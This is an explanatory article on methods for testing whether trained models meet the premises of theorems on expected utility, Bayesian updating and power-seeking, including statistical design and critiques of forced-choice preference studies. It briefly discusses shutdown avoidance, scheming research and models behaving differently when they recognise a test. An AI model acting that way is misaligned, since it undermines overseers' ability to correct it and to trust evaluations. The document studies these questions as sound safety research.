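# Testing whether trained models satisfy the premises of formal results

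## What formal results assume about AI systems

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Some alignment researchers borrow theorems from economics, statistics and decision theory, or prove new ones, to predict how an advanced system would behave. For example, they study whether it would act as if it had a single goal or avoid attempts to switch it off. They use theorems partly because nobody can run experiments on systems that haven't been built yet.

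Each of these theorems has the form "if the system has property P, then conclusion C holds". A sound proof guarantees C for every system that has P, but it doesn't show whether a particular system has P. Similarly, an engineer can't use a formula for the load a steel beam can carry without knowing the strength of the steel. If the system lacks P, the theorem gives no evidence for or against C, which may still hold for some other reason.

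A designer can sometimes tell whether P holds for hand-written software by reading its specification. A trained model's behaviour instead comes from a procedure that adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the model's outputs score well, so researchers have to find out the model's properties afterwards, mostly by experiment.

### The vocabulary of the theorems

A policy is a rule that takes a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. A chess program's policy maps board positions to moves. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to a state or an action, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more reward. A utility function assigns scores to outcomes so that the system chooses the higher-scoring options, and an observer infers it from those choices. A policy trained on one reward may choose as if it valued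 something else, so its utility function can differ from the reward.

Prior and posterior are terms from the theory of belief. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and an observer's prior gives each possibility a probability of one half. The coin lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of "two-headed" to two thirds, which is the posterior. After a second head, it rises to four fifths.

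A language model is a neural network that computes, for any text, a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate text, a program samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how far the samples stray from the most likely token. The model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, but its behaviour adapts to the text it is given. For example, after a few product reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", it will usually label the next review too. Researchers call this in-context learning.

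Because a model's answers are sampled, it may choose different options when asked the same question twice. A tester therefore gets a frequency, such as 70 percent for the first option, whereas most of the theorems concern definite preferences without noise. This mismatch can make a premise fail for almost trivial reasons. For example, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) considers the requirement that a model always answer with one of the options offered. This requirement cannot hold exactly at any temperature above zero, because the model gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability. A useful check has to measure how far the model departs from a premise, and someone has to decide how large a departure is acceptable.

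### Four premises

The best-known premise is that a system has one consistent preference ordering. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made it precise in the 1940s for choices between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Write L ≽ M when the agent likes L at least as much as M, and L ≻ M when it strictly prefers L. Their theorem needs four axioms, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) turns into tests for language models:

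- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- Independence: if L ≻ M, then mixing both with the same third lottery N, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

The conclusion is that there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when the probability-weighted average of u is at least as high for L as for M. Conversely, any agent with such a u satisfies the axioms. Economists call a two-way result like this a representation theorem. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) recommends such theorems as a basis for testing AI systems, because a tester can look for violations in the model's own answers without outside data on which answers are right. He also warns that the axioms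 do not determine which u the agent has, so a model could pass every test and still have a terrible objective.

Bayesian updating enters through a theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. Its premise is exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence of observations does not depend on their order: heads, heads, tails is exactly as likely as tails, heads, heads. If a system's predictions for an endless run of such observations are exchangeable, they coincide with those of a reasoner who starts from a prior over some hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The theorem matters for language models because it offers a way to ask whether in-context learning amounts to Bayesian inference without looking inside the network. Bayesian updating is the conclusion here, and other arguments then take it as a premise of their own. (De Finetti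 also proved a theorem about bets and stated probabilities, which Andrews uses and which calls for a different test.)

Some of the most-cited results about dangerous AI assume near-optimal behaviour. A policy is optimal for a reward function when no other policy collects more reward on average. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown. The proof covers only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and they expect, without proof, that the main conclusions carry over. Two of them, Turner and Tadepalli, later dropped the optimality requirement in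 *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, noting that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study what an agent does in a situation unlike any it trained on, assuming it keeps the goal it learned in training. Their example is the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training record equally well, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals that fit the record the training-compatible goal set, and prove that most goals in it lead the agent to avoid shutdown in the new situation. The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the set,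 and that no training state is reachable from the new one, along with several more technical conditions. They call for work on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

### The theorem and the claim that its premises hold

Discussions of advanced AI often conflate an undisputed theorem, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, with the prediction that sufficiently capable systems will satisfy its premises. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* separates the two for today's models. It treats the axioms of rational choice as restrictions to evaluate, because they do not follow from a language model's architecture.

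The usual argument for the prediction is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he likes better, and after three swaps he holds the contract he began with and is $60 poorer. The argument is that capable systems will not let others exploit them like this, so they will satisfy the axioms and therefore maximise expected utility.

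The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows that an agent that avoids exploitation must maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve exploitation. De Finetti's result on bets does involve a sure loss, but it constrains only probabilities, not preferences. The complete class theorem of statistics shows that policies that do not maximise expected utility are dominated, but it assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments remain, but they need substantive assumptions of their own.

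Thornley objects most strongly to completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes it prefer that one. But it may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its own long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

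Suppose the agent holds the egg (A) and knows it will be offered the album (B) for the egg, then the egg less a dollar (A−) for the album. Neither trade goes against a preference, so the agent may accept both and end with A− when it could have kept A. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has traded away A refuses A− and keeps the album. He argues that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its own later choices, the policy never makes it act against a preference and defeats every money pump for completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits Petersen with a formal rule that gives agents with incomplete preferences the same protection.

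Gustafsson agrees that the two-offer pump does not force anyone to lose. He builds a four-step version in which an agent that takes sensible precautions pays at the first step for something it could have had free. The construction depends on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Thornley's policy breaks this principle because it lets the lost egg influence a later choice. In a forum reply to a proposal of this kind, Gustafsson wrote that the earlier availability of A should no longer concern the agent, so it has no reason to rule out A− at the second offer.

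That principle is the key assumption, and it seems more convincing as a standard for ideal reasoners than as a prediction about trained systems. Earlier offers usually remain in a language model's context, and nothing in the model's design prevents them from affecting what it does next. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

Some other defenders of completeness argue that in a world full of chance events, a policy like Thornley's fills in the missing preferences over time, so the agent would do better to complete them in advance. Thornley answers that an agent with a model of future trades can already plan around them, and that losses from trades it could not foresee result from a lack of knowledge, not a fault in its preferences. Others argue that completeness is simply reasonable, and that critics should give an example of a highly capable, useful system without it. Possible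 examples include a system for which comparing everything would take too much computation, one that has absorbed human values along with their gaps, and one trained to fall back on a default in unfamiliar situations. The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes, thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

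Another, milder reply is that everyone knew about the extra premises and left them out only when putting the mathematics into English. One critic of Thornley offered a theorem that shows how easily a premise can be left out. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no round trip ever costs the agent money, its preferences contain no cycles. But defining a price for every pair of worlds already assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, so a reader who looks only at the stated conditions will miss the premise most in need of checking.

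Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences, and Thornley disagrees. Even if Gustafsson is right, a trained model may lack complete preferences because it is irrational, and if Thornley is right, a model may still have them. The tests that Andrews surveys have mixed results. Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though fewer when models reasoned for longer, while Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models largely satisfy the expected utility axioms.

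*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that alignment data generally come from people who must pick one of two options, so they cannot answer "I cannot compare these." A test that forces a model to choose also cannot show that the model finds two options incomparable, unless the tester slightly improves one option and checks whether the choice changes.

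A well-designed check tends to measure how closely a model fits a premise. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), 36 of 60 sets of choices from five models fitted a single ranking of moral principles. Only 8 still did when the test also required the models to choose decisively, at least nine times in ten. The table gives a comparable quantity for each of the four theorems.

| Theorem | Premise to check | Measurable quantity |
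|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern: choices maximise expected utility | Preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent | Share of choice sets that fit one ranking; how often a small improvement to one option changes the choice |
| De Finetti: predictions match Bayesian updating from a prior | Predictions are exchangeable | Change in the forecast when the same examples appear in a different order |
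| Turner and colleagues: most reward functions favour keeping options open | The policy is optimal for its reward function | Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result on the same task |
| Krakovna and Kramar: most training-compatible goals lead to shutdown avoidance | The agent learned a goal in training and keeps it in new situations | Movement of behaviour away from the assigned goal when the context changes |

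## Turning a premise into a test

To turn a quantity such as "the share of choice sets that fit one ranking" into a test, a tester has to decide which version of the model to measure, how much noise to expect and how large a departure from the premise to accept. The tester can make these decisions in seven steps. In the running example, the tester checks whether a model's preferences are transitive across ten outcomes, which form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

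### 1. Write the premise with its quantifiers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's transitivity axiom covers every group of three lotteries, so one real cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) refutes it. Few trained models would pass that test, so a tester will usually check an approximate version, for example that the model's preferences contain no cycle in at least 99 percent of the groups tested. The original theorem does not cover the approximate version. Someone has to show separately that its conclusion still holds when there are a few cycles.

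Premises with "some" need the most care. No experiment could count against the premise that a policy is optimal for some reward function, because this is true of every possible policy. The premise that a policy is optimal for the reward used in training can be tested, because it can be false.

Writing a premise out also shows what is missing from it. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined research that gives opinion surveys to language models to see which culture's values their answers match. Much of that research assumed that the result is a property of the model. They stated this as an explicit assumption, called stability, that the result generally stays the same when the tester changes the form of the survey but not its meaning. This makes it clear which experiment to run, but "generally" doesn't specify a numerical threshold. As a benchmark,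 they used the standard deviation between countries' answers in human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### 2. Say which object must satisfy it

The narrowest object a tester could examine is a single forward pass, which turns one text into probabilities for the next token. A tester with access to those probabilities can read the values for "A" and "B" without sampling. A conversation is a wider object, because earlier answers stay in the text and can influence later ones. The tester may instead care about the distribution of answers over many fresh conversations, or about the complete system people use, including its tools, standing instructions and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. De Finetti's theorem concerns probabilities, a money pump works on a sequence of choices, and Krakovna and Kramar's result concerns an agent that acts.

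A measurement taken through one interface, or with one set of instructions, may not hold for another. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, put 18 value dilemmas to nine models, 40 times each, and summarised the answers in an index that is 0 when a model splits its choices evenly on every dilemma and 1 when it always makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 through Anthropic's subscription command-line client and 0.66 through the raw API. In a separate experiment on the raw API, adding the kind of standing instructions that an agent usually gets shifted its choices.

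A failure rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model produced a response that scored as more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what a user would experience.

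### 3. Derive a testable implication

A testable implication is necessary if it holds whenever the premise is true, so that its failure refutes the premise. It is sufficient if the premise is true whenever it holds. If a model gives one definite answer for each pair among ten outcomes, its answers fit a ranking exactly when they contain no cycles, so the absence of cycles is both necessary and sufficient. That conclusion covers only those ten outcomes on that occasion. Most usable implications, including the martingale test of Bayesian updating, are only necessary.

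Agreement with human answers is a popular measure of a model's judgement, but human answers are themselves uncertain, and a model could reason well without reproducing them, as Alexander and Kling (2026) point out in *Validity Without Ground Truth*. They borrow a better approach from economists who value goods without a market price, such as clean rivers, by asking people how they would vote on a policy that costs money. Nobody knows the right answer, but economists know how answers should change when the policy or the household changes. Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey about water quality and asked them to advise a household on its vote. The models should recommend a yes vote less often as the tax rises, value a larger improvement at least as much as a smaller one that it contains, and give higher values for households with higher incomes.

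Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed all of these tests that Alexander and Kling could score, but this doesn't show that the models gave good advice. Their values for clean water averaged about four and six times the human estimates, and Alexander and Kling note that a model could pass with a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of income.

An implication may also depend on an assumption that is not in the theorem. Transitivity is about preferences, but the tester sees noisy choices, so the test needs an assumption that connects the two. For instance, transitive preferences alone do not imply strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter rule about how often a model picks each option. The rule does follow if each option has one fixed hidden score and the model compares scores plus noise, where the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. A model that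 violates the rule may still have transitive preferences, because the assumption about noise may be false.

### 4. Choose a statistic and a null model

The obvious statistic for transitivity is the share of groups of three outcomes that contain a cycle. Suppose a system has a perfect ranking of ten outcomes but picks the worse option 10 percent of the time, independently on each question. For a group with true order A, B, C, a cycle appears if only the A–C answer is wrong (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081) or if only that answer is right (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009). The total is 9 percent, or about 11 of the 120 groups, so a tester should expect about 11 cycles even from a system with a perfect ranking and this error rate. A system that is indifferent between all ten outcomes and answers at random produces a cycle in 25 percent of groups, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles.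 For more complicated statistics, the tester simulates thousands of such systems and looks at where the real model falls among them.

Intuition about the null model is often wrong. Won and colleagues counted the dilemmas on which a model gave mostly the same letter before and after the two options swapped places, which suggests that it is answering by letter. With 20 answers in each order, and ties not counted as a match, an indifferent model would do this on 34 percent of dilemmas, rather than the half one might expect. Opus matched on 11 of 18 dilemmas, which is unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.017). Claude Sonnet 5 matched on 9 of 18, which chance could plausibly explain (p ≈ 0.12), and they reported its result as undetermined.

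The null model should also include the most mundane explanation of the data. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Nim once produced a 16-sign "sentence" that repeatedly asked for an orange. His trainer, Herb Terrace, came to ask whether the animals were signing roughly at random until they got a treat. Earlier researchers had not stated this as a null hypothesis, so they had not designed experiments that could rule it out. A language model's equivalent might be a habit of agreeing, or of always choosing the first option.

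Rejecting a null model does not establish any particular alternative. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares the usual model, which assumes one hidden ranking, with a model that has several. A system that switches between rankings can produce preference cycles even when each ranking is consistent.

### 5. Fix a tolerance before looking

Statisticians call the smallest departure that would matter the smallest effect size of interest. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say that no universal rule sets this value and show how to justify a choice. Suppose a drug halves a muscle's force and researchers suspect that acidification is the cause. If earlier work shows that a change of about 0.3 pH units would weaken a muscle this much, they might treat any change within 0.1 units as too small to explain the effect.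 Someone testing a theorem's premise can likewise work out how many cycles, or how much regret, would make the argument for the theorem's conclusion fail, and set the tolerance below that.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the tolerance before seeing the results. Someone who already knows that 3 percent of groups contain cycles will find reasons to accept 5 percent. Alexander and Kling ran an exploratory round in September 2026, then recorded their predictions for the income and regional tests in a version-control system before running a second round a week later. Khan and colleagues also recommend this practice, called pre-registration, because a researcher who can choose the survey format after seeing results can make a model appear to have a wide range of values.

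### 6. Add a positive control

A model can appear to satisfy a premise because its answers don't depend on the question. In Alexander and Kling's first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even when the policy would cost a household earning $75,000 a year $3,000 annually. It produced only one violation, within noise, of the rule that a larger improvement is worth at least as much as a smaller one, but votes like these provide almost no test of that rule. Changing the price worked as a positive control, because any sensible adviser would respond to it. For transitivity, a tester could instruct a model to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and check that the statistic detects the cycle.

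Kaur explains how to weigh a clean result using a procedure's detection and false alarm rates. Suppose a procedure detects a violation in 90 percent of runs on a model known to have one and raises an alarm in 10 percent of runs on a model known to be fine. One clean run then cuts the odds of a violation by a factor of nine (0.1 ÷ 0.9). If the false alarm rate is 85 percent instead, each clean run cuts the odds by only a third, and five clean runs reduce them less than one clean run of the first procedure. Laboratories often build reference models with a known capability, but according to Kaur almost none publish the detection rate. Even a published rate will be too optimistic if the target model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

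### 7. Choose the contexts to sample

A clean result applies only to the kinds of situations the tester sampled. Kaur constructs a case in which violations occur only in one type of situation, which is very rare in the test and very common in use. A test of any size can then come out clean while the violation rate in use is close to 100 percent. The test data can't rule this out, so the tester needs a separate argument that the situations in the test are like those in use.

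The contexts used in a test often differ from those the premise covers. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the prompts represent real attacks. Khan and colleagues found that how countries or models compare on one or two cultural dimensions predicted their grouping on all six little better than guessing. For a theorem about shutdown, the relevant contexts are those in which the model could avoid shutdown, and a tester will have to construct most of them.

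### Why failing to find a violation proves little

An ordinary significance test assumes that the premise holds and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising enough under it. A non-significant result shows only that the test did not detect a violation. Small or noisy experiments almost always produce this result, so a tester who treats "not significant" as confirmation can confirm any premise by collecting too little data.

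An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the violation is at least as large as the tolerance, which the data must then reject. Tomek and colleagues describe the standard method, which uses two one-sided tests to rule out violations above the upper limit and below the lower limit. At the usual 5 percent level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the tolerance.

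Suppose the premise is that a model's choices do not depend on which option comes first, and the model picks a certain option about half the time. The tester has set a tolerance of 5 percentage points, and the observed difference between the two orders is 2 points.

| Answers in each order | 90% confidence interval, in points | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.6 to 13.6 | No significant difference | Inconclusive |
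| 2,000 | −0.6 to 4.6 | No significant difference | Within tolerance |
| 20,000 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Significant difference | Within tolerance |

With 100 answers, the tester cannot rule out an effect of 13 points, but with 20,000 the tester can conclude that there is an effect and that it is too small to matter.

The calculation is simpler for violations that either happen or don't. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit on the rate, at 95 percent confidence, of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 300 trials without a violation, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. To bring the upper limit below a tolerance of 0.1 percent, the tester needs 2,995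 clean trials, or 3,000 by the approximation. If one violation occurs, the tester needs about 4,740 trials.

Doctors use the same formula to plan small trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the example of a cancer drug that damages the hearing of up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90 percent confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31 percent. Tests of language models sometimes use even fewer trials per question. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7 percent of prompt-model combinations showed no failure in three samples. By the formula, any of those combinations could still fail up to 63 percent of the time.

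These numbers assume that the trials are independent, but ten paraphrases of one question are not independent trials. Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. With clusters of ten and ρ = 0.1, 300 trials are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the 1 percent bound rises to roughly 1.9 percent.

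How strict the tester should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator thinks that wrongly accepting an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. Clean results then have to cut those odds 100-fold. Distinguishing a violation rate of 1 percent from one half as large takes 915 trials without a violation. The same comparison takes 9,204 trials at 0.1 percent and about 92,000 at 0.01 percent. For much rarer violations, this method becomes impractical and other evidence is needed.

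### Premises that no behaviour can refute

More data does not help with some premises. If a reward function gives the same amount in every state, such as zero, all policies collect the same total, so every policy is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and these always include the constant ones. The paper uses rules of thumb to choose among the rest. One of them, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, prefers rewards that are non-zero in only a few states.

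Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is worse when the agent may be irrational. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. Any reward fits any behaviour if the tester is free to choose the planner. Here are three explanations that fit every policy perfectly:

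- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces this policy whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for each action that the policy takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for each action that the policy takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

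Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, because a short program can build each of these explanations from the policy itself, so almost nothing is simpler. For any sensible account of what an agent wants, there is another of about the same length in which the agent wants the exact opposite and plans perversely. This part of their argument is semi-formal, since the length of an explanation depends on the programming language used to express it. They conclude that the missing information has to come from assumptions that nobody can infer from the behaviour.

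Stronger assumptions about the planner narrow the set of rewards that could explain an agent's behavior. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a constant reward no longer explains every behavior if the agent follows maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which optimizes for randomness in the agent's actions as well as for reward. Observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments can reveal its reward up to a constant. But a tester who relies on this result has replaced one premise about the agent with another.

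The tester has to fix the reward before testing optimality, and has to take it from something other than the behaviour under test, such as the reward used in training, the score on a task, or a goal written in the instructions. If the tester picks the reward after watching the agent run, they can choose one that fits whatever it did, and the agent cannot fail the test. For example, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin did badly by the reward "reach the coin" but well by "reach the end".

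Preference tests have a similar loophole. The professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A counts as consistent if the tester treats "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" as different outcomes. The tester therefore also has to settle the list of outcomes beforehand.

### What an "A or B" question measures

Most preference tests ask a model to reply with a letter, which the tester interprets as a preference. Psychologists call the evidence for such an interpretation construct validity, which *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) defines as the accumulated evidence that supports a particular interpretation of a score. The same paper cites a finding that trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or a new order of examples, can change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A premise check that uses a poorly validated question can therefore pass or fail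 because of the question rather than the model's preferences.

Khan and colleagues gave 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied the format, for example by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the text of the answer. Such changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the 0.114 that separates countries. They also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o ranked the countries on a four-point scale that forced a preference, but when given a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison. This is not an exact replication, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates from a utility model. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain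 that the forced answers show a deep-seated ranking.

Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's answer to a personality questionnaire comes from the format. They told 13 small open models to play one of five characters, and used five versions each of the character description, the instruction, the question and the answer symbols. Only the character should change the answers. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols (1 to 5, or A to E) moved the answers more than paraphrasing the question or the character did. Even in the largest models, with 14 billion parameters, the format explained more of the variation than the character for some questions. The study covers only small models with reasoning switched off, but its design is useful for models of any size because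 it compares the effect of the format with the effect the tester wants to measure.

The usual remedy for a bias towards one position is to ask each question in both orders and average the results. Won and colleagues found that this can hide the problem. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in each order, so its average was 50 percent, the same as for a model with no preference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas when it had little room to reason, but on only 22 percent of them once reasoning was on. A completeness test could therefore record a preference when the model is only favouring a letter, and a test that averages the two orders could record indifference when the model never engaged with the options. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of questions on which the letter stays the same alongside any average.

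Neutral answers can be hard to interpret. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two values in the abstract. Depending on the model, 48 to 100 percent of the answers were neutral. A forced choice would have recorded all of these as preferences. But a model may have learned in training to say "depends" out of caution, so a high rate of neutral answers does not prove that it lacks preferences. The small-improvement check for incomparable options can supply further evidence.

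Refusals cause a similar problem. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models refused more when the prompt did not insist on an answer. On a task about judging offensive text, the older model Llama 2 13B refused 74 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 refused 10.3 percent of Won and colleagues' forced choices through the raw interface, but none through the command-line client. When it refused, it sometimes objected that a one-letter answer would distort a judgement that depends on the situation. Testers who discard refusals measure preferences only on the questions the model answered. If they use a stricter prompt to prevent refusals, they may be measuring how well the model follows instructions.

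## Testing whether choices fit one preference ordering

Researchers call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Much of the disagreement between studies that test for coherence comes from their different assumptions about the noise in a model's answers.

### The forced-choice procedure

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, none newer than 2024. Each prompt presented two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked the model to answer with the letter of the one it would prefer. They ran each prompt ten times and then ten more times with the outcomes swapped, all at temperature 1, and pooled the answers into one choice rate for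 the pair.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a score to each outcome. They then added pairs of outcomes that had close scores and had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the scores.

The scores come from a random utility model. Each option has one hidden score, every choice adds independent random noise to both scores, and the option with the higher total wins. Mazeika and colleagues used the Thurstonian version, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the noise follows a normal distribution. An outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

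P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. If two outcomes have scores one unit apart and each has a variance of 1, the model picks the better one 76 percent of the time.

They then used the fitted scores to predict choices on held-out pairs. Accuracy rose with model size, and they concluded that larger models choose more like agents with a utility function. But before scoring the predictions, they replaced each choice rate with the option chosen more often, so a 55 percent preference counted the same as a 100 percent preference. Accuracy therefore tests whether the scores put the options in the right order, but not whether the formula correctly describes the noise in the choices.

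To measure completeness, they used a proxy, the average confidence with which a model prefers one option when the pair is presented in both orders. Larger models scored higher. The researchers noted that a model could choose decisively and still have randomly arranged preferences. The proxy also gives a low score to a model that is truly indifferent between many outcomes, even though its preferences are complete, and a high score to a model that cannot compare two outcomes but always picks the longer description.

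Some models always answered "A" for certain pairs, whichever outcome was labeled A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because pooling the answers from both orders gives each outcome 50 percent, and the utility model then fits better. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money when the offer rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000.

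This pattern fits indifference near $3,000, but it also fits a preferential gap, since an agent that cannot compare $3,000 with a car may still have a clear preference at $10,000. The small-improvement check, with an offer slightly above $3,000, could distinguish them. If the answers are noisy, the extra sum has to be large enough to detect but small compared with the gap.

Researchers tested transitivity by drawing groups of three outcomes at random and computing the probability of a preference cycle. This probability fell below 1 percent for the largest models.

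### What a low cycle rate leaves open

Coin flips would produce a cycle in 25 percent of triples, so a rate below 1 percent is strong evidence that the models weren't answering at random. A perfect ranking with errors in about 1 percent of comparisons would produce a similar rate. The list of outcomes probably helped keep the rate low, though, because random triples from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid strikes contain many lopsided comparisons. A system with only a rough sense of good and bad will get those right.

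A cycle count can also miss an inconsistency in how often a model chooses each option. If a model picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C 60 percent, its majority choices follow the ranking A, B, C and contain no cycle. But strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 90 percent of the time, the higher of the other two rates, so it falls short by 30 percentage points.

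A tester who draws one answer per pair, instead of using the usual choice, will find a cycle in this triple 33 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6). Coin flips would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. The average over many triples will still be low if few are like this one.

Choice rates can distinguish between several explanations that a count of the model's usual choices cannot. The model may follow one ranking most of the time, with no further restriction on its choice rates. It may have one score per option, with the same amount of noise for all options or a different amount for each. Or it may have several complete rankings and draw one for each answer. The table shows which of these explanations allow each of four sets of choice rates.

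| A over B, B over C, A over C | One ranking, followed more often than not | One score each, same noise | One score each, own normal noise | Several rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.92, 0.54, 0.58 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | Yes | No | No | No |

The second row arises when A and B have scores of 0.4 and 0.2, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and C has a score of 0 with noise of standard deviation 2. The model easily tells A from B, but its judgement of C varies so much that both comparisons with C are close to 50/50.

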